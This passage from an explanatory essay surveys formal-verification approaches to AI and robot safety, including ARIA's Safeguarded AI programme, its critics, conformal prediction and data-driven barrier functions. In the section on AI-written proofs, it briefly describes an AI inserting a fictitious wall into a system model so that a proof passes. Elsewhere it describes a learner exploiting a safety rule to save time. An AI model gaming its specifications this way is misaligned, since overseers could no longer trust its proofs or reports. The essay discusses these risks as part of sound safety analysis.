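Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is hard to dispute, and Alice's trouble at the intersection is an example of the problems unstated assumptions can cause.

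### What became of the British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

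The plan has changed a good deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its work on training specialised AI models because general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities he wanted would soon arrive anyway. The programme moved the £18 million for this work into tools for modelling and proof. Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he is now an adviser. *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

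ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new cybersecurity projects worth £22 million, while the first-round physical projects run to their scheduled end. The page reports progress on one first-round project, which covers supply chains for medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified where guaranteed AI would be most useful. This work is preparatory, and has not yet led to any machine running under a guarantee.

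So the programme hasn't tested whether guarantees can hold in open environments. ARIA says it changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the change isn't evidence that they can't. Ammann still wants to move on to physical systems as the tools mature, and her list of possible applications includes robots in human environments.

### Proofs about symbols

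Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check its landing software for internal faults, but nobody had proved that the rover would land. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions, and about half of all missions have failed. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

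Dickson accepts that formal verification makes driverless cars safer, but he expects guarantees only about rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods. He also thinks the more serious threats from AI are harder to model than traffic. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require predicting its effect on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell covered 20 minutes of the cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require starting data. A map of one millionth of a human brain took Google's researchers years and filled 1.4 petabytes.

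A reader's reply on the same page accuses Dickson of attacking a straw man. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which doesn't require simulating bodies. This is much easier to prove, but the guarantee doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list. Hatfield-Dodds agrees with Dickson on the biology, and says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the stronger proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

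Dickson's argument is strongest where no simple limit on the outcome exists. A proof that a robot is safe near a pedestrian doesn't have to simulate her brain, because assuming a top speed for her covers everything she might decide to do. The model is crude, but it errs on the safe side. Nobody knows a comparable limit for what an unfamiliar virus may do in a body, or for what a reader may do with a chatbot's answer.

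He also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof. It could have a defective transistor or a hidden change to its software, so he expects guarantees to require continuous physical inspection. An operator can arrange this for a fleet of mine trucks more easily than a pedestrian can for a passing car.

### Combining models with learning

David Harel and Joseph Sifakis, who work in formal methods, raise a less sweeping objection. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023), they argue that autonomous systems are too complex for traditional model-based techniques. They also reject controllers built entirely with machine learning, because nobody can explain or rigorously validate them. They recommend a hybrid design that uses neural networks for perception and a model-based program for as many decisions as possible.

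One suggestion for machines that combine conventional and learned parts is "relative verification", in which engineers prove that the conventional parts work correctly if the learned parts do. They must still define what a correct neural network is, probably in terms of how often it is right.

Sifakis and Harel don't think anyone can verify traffic as a whole, because the number of vehicles and their connections keep changing. Parts that are safe on their own can also work badly together. If four cars reach a four-way stop at the same time and each strictly gives way to the next, none of them will move. For the complete system, Sifakis and Harel rely on simulation and testing, but they reject the usual practice of counting simulated miles. A million miles on an empty motorway are little evidence of how a car handles roundabouts, so engineers first need a way to measure which situations they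 have covered.

Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, offer a guarantee for the car's decisions alone. They divide driving into types of situation, such as overtaking, entering a main road or crossing at traffic lights, with a control policy for each. They prove that if every policy is safe in its own type of situation, the car is safe in any sequence of them, provided that the transitions meet some easily checked conditions. A short list of proofs can therefore cover every journey made up of these situations. The guarantee covers only the control policies, however, so it wouldn't protect a cyclist whom the cameras had missed.

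Dalrymple and colleagues also use learned components, monitors and backups. The disagreement is over whether a guarantee for the complete system is realistic. The answer depends on three problems that more computing, better data and better proof tools affect in different ways.

### Recognising what is there

A proof tool can't establish that a network recognises pedestrians, because nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole car. "Don't hit anyone" is a precise rule. But proving that the car follows it still requires an assumption about how often the car fails to detect people.

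Better data and the computing power to train on it help most here. Additional sensors also help, but less than they would if their failures were independent. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. But if half of each sensor's misses happen in fog, and fog affects one encounter in 1,000, then each sensor misses one pedestrian in 20 when it is foggy. Even if their failures are otherwise independent, both then miss the same person about once in 400,000 encounters, which is 250 times as often.

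### Listing what may happen

More computing power and better proof tools help a verifier check a longer list of possible events, but they cannot show that the list is complete. Sifakis and Harel cite a catalogue of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, in nine categories, and consider it prohibitive to design a countermeasure for each in advance.

Data from the road adds events nobody had imagined, but only after they have happened somewhere. The machine can also make the data out of date by changing how people drive. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around automated cars once they get used to them. A million safe miles from the first year would then be weak evidence of safety in the third.

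A designer can make the list less important by assuming very little, for instance that anything on the road may move in any direction up to some maximum speed. This makes the machine more cautious, like the robot that couldn't get through the doorway. Sifakis and Harel see more promise in restricting where a vehicle may drive, because this reduces the kinds of encounter it can have and lets the operator install extra sensors.

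### Saying what counts as harm

Harm from a cart means contact with a person, but harm from a nursing robot might include a late dose, a bruise from a necessary lift or an embarrassing remark. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases.

Engineers usually substitute something measurable for safety itself, but a machine that optimises hard can satisfy the substitute and still defeat its purpose. For instance, the ground robot's passive safety rule permits it to stop abruptly in front of a heavy trolley. An ordinary planner might do this by accident, but a learning system would do it regularly if it saved time.

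More computing power doesn't settle what people want. Data on their choices helps somewhat, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited data usually fits several different sets of preferences. If hospital staff always step aside for a robot, they may want fast deliveries or they may be afraid of it. Proof tools can reveal that two rules conflict, as synthesis did for the invented lock, and AI could look for cases where two versions of a rule give different results, but someone still has to choose between the versions. Ammann treats this partly as a political question and wants the people affected to deliberate about which risks are acceptable.

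### Proofs written by AI

Formal proof has always taken a lot of work. Ammann's example of what it can achieve is HACMS, a US defence research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. Such proofs were impractical for most projects because the effort needed rose too fast with the size of the system.

AI may change this. Ammann cites a 2026 test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. That test measured coding rather than proving, for which she cites 2025 research on AI that does olympiad-level mathematics in a formal language. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, describes a small software example. A neural network learned to add numbers, another program extracted its method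 as Python code, and a formal proof then showed that the code adds any numbers correctly. ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects are meant to find out whether AI can do this for software and hardware in everyday use, but none of this work is yet a proof about a physical machine.

If a small core like KeYmaera X's checks every step of a proof, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Dalrymple told ARIA that such a checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, since the proof has to cover all cases.

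But the checker only confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. If the warehouse cart's model overstates its braking rate, the cart may overrun the line, however long the proof took. The correct rate has to be measured in a braking test on the actual floor. Dickson likewise says that AI in general has been useful for proving theorems, but that modelling and specification are harder.

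Making proofs easier to produce can still improve models indirectly. Kabra and colleagues needed a new proof each time they made their freight train controller more efficient. If proofs took almost no effort, engineers could model the physics in more detail, repeat the proof after every software update, and try hundreds of braking rates to find how large an error the design can tolerate.

Letting the AI write the model as well as the proof also creates a new danger. To deliver a valid proof, it could add a nonexistent wall at the stop line to the cart's model, and the proof would still pass the checker. Ammann expects that as proofs become more common, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions. It also plans monitors that compare observations with the model during operation, much as ModelPlex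 does.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

### A guarantee for nine cases in ten

If engineers can't specify a reliable limit, they can estimate one from data and state how often it will hold. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys several hundred papers on such guarantees. It mentions a related technique, conformal prediction, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

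Suppose a hospital robot predicts where each person will be one second later. In nine trials, its predictions were wrong by these distances:

0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 metres

If the tenth trial resembles the first nine, each of the ten errors is equally likely to be the largest. The new error therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding all the others. The largest of the first nine was 0.60 metres, so the new one has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no more than that. The robot can add 0.60 metres to its safe distance and claim 90 per cent coverage. It needs no model of how people walk, and the predictor can be a neural network that nobody understands.

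The claim depends on exchangeability, which means the ten errors were equally likely to have come in any order. Suppose the trials took place on a quiet afternoon, and the robot then operates during a fire alarm, when people run and every error doubles. A margin of 60 centimetres is now enough only where the old error would have been 30 centimetres or less, as it was in five of the nine trials. Coverage falls to about half, while the robot's software still reports 90 per cent. A thousand more trials on quiet afternoons would not help. The robot needs data from alarms, or a monitor that detects the change and a fallback that doesn't depend on the prediction.

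Even without an alarm, the 90 per cent is an average over all the people the robot passes. If one person in ten turns suddenly, the robot could be wrong about every one of them and still meet its target. A robot that passes 100 people a day can be expected to make about ten errors above the limit. Stricter targets need far more data. For example, setting a limit that fails at most once in a million cases takes at least 999,999 trials.

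### Barrier functions learned from data

The water-treatment plant's barrier function came from known equations. If the equations are unknown, an engineer can choose a formula with adjustable coefficients, run the machine from many states and fit the coefficients so that the barrier conditions hold in every run. Samari and colleagues distinguish three ways of extending the result to untested states.

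The scenario approach draws the states at random. With v coefficients, the number of samples

N ≥ (2/ε₁)(ln(1/ε₂) + v + 1)

ensures, with confidence 1 − ε₂, that the conditions fail in at most a share ε₁ of the states. For five coefficients, a share of 1 per cent and a one in ten billion chance that the claim is wrong, 5,806 samples are enough. Reducing the share to one in a million takes about 58 million.

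The 1 per cent is a share of states, so the robot may meet bad states on more than 1 per cent of its journeys. If they form a strip across the only corridor, it crosses them on every trip. Samari and colleagues warn that the method can't exclude rare but critical violations. It also needs independent samples, each from a fresh start of the machine, so they consider it mainly suitable for simulators, where the guarantee applies to the simulator rather than the real machine.

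A second method covers the states between samples by assuming a limit on how fast the barrier condition can change. Suppose the condition requires a quantity to be zero or less, every sample gives −0.2 or lower, and the quantity changes by at most 2 per metre. If no state is more than 5 centimetres from a sample, the quantity is at most −0.1 everywhere. At 15 centimetres it could reach +0.1, and the guarantee is lost. When the samples are close enough, the guarantee covers every state, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, as on the aircraft's grid. The method also requires knowing the limit of 2 per metre. A patch of ice with a sharp edge, small enough to lie between two samples, would violate that limit.

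The remaining methods assume a particular form for the equations and need much less data. If a machine's next state is ax + bu, where x is its present state and u is the command, two informative measurements are enough to find a and b. For example, if state 1 with no command leads to 0.9, then a is 0.9. If state 0.9 with a command of 1 then leads to 1.31, b is 0.5. The equation can then predict the next state for any state and command, including those far outside the test. But real tyres respond linearly only until they start to slide, and two gentle measurements on a dry road can't show where that happens.
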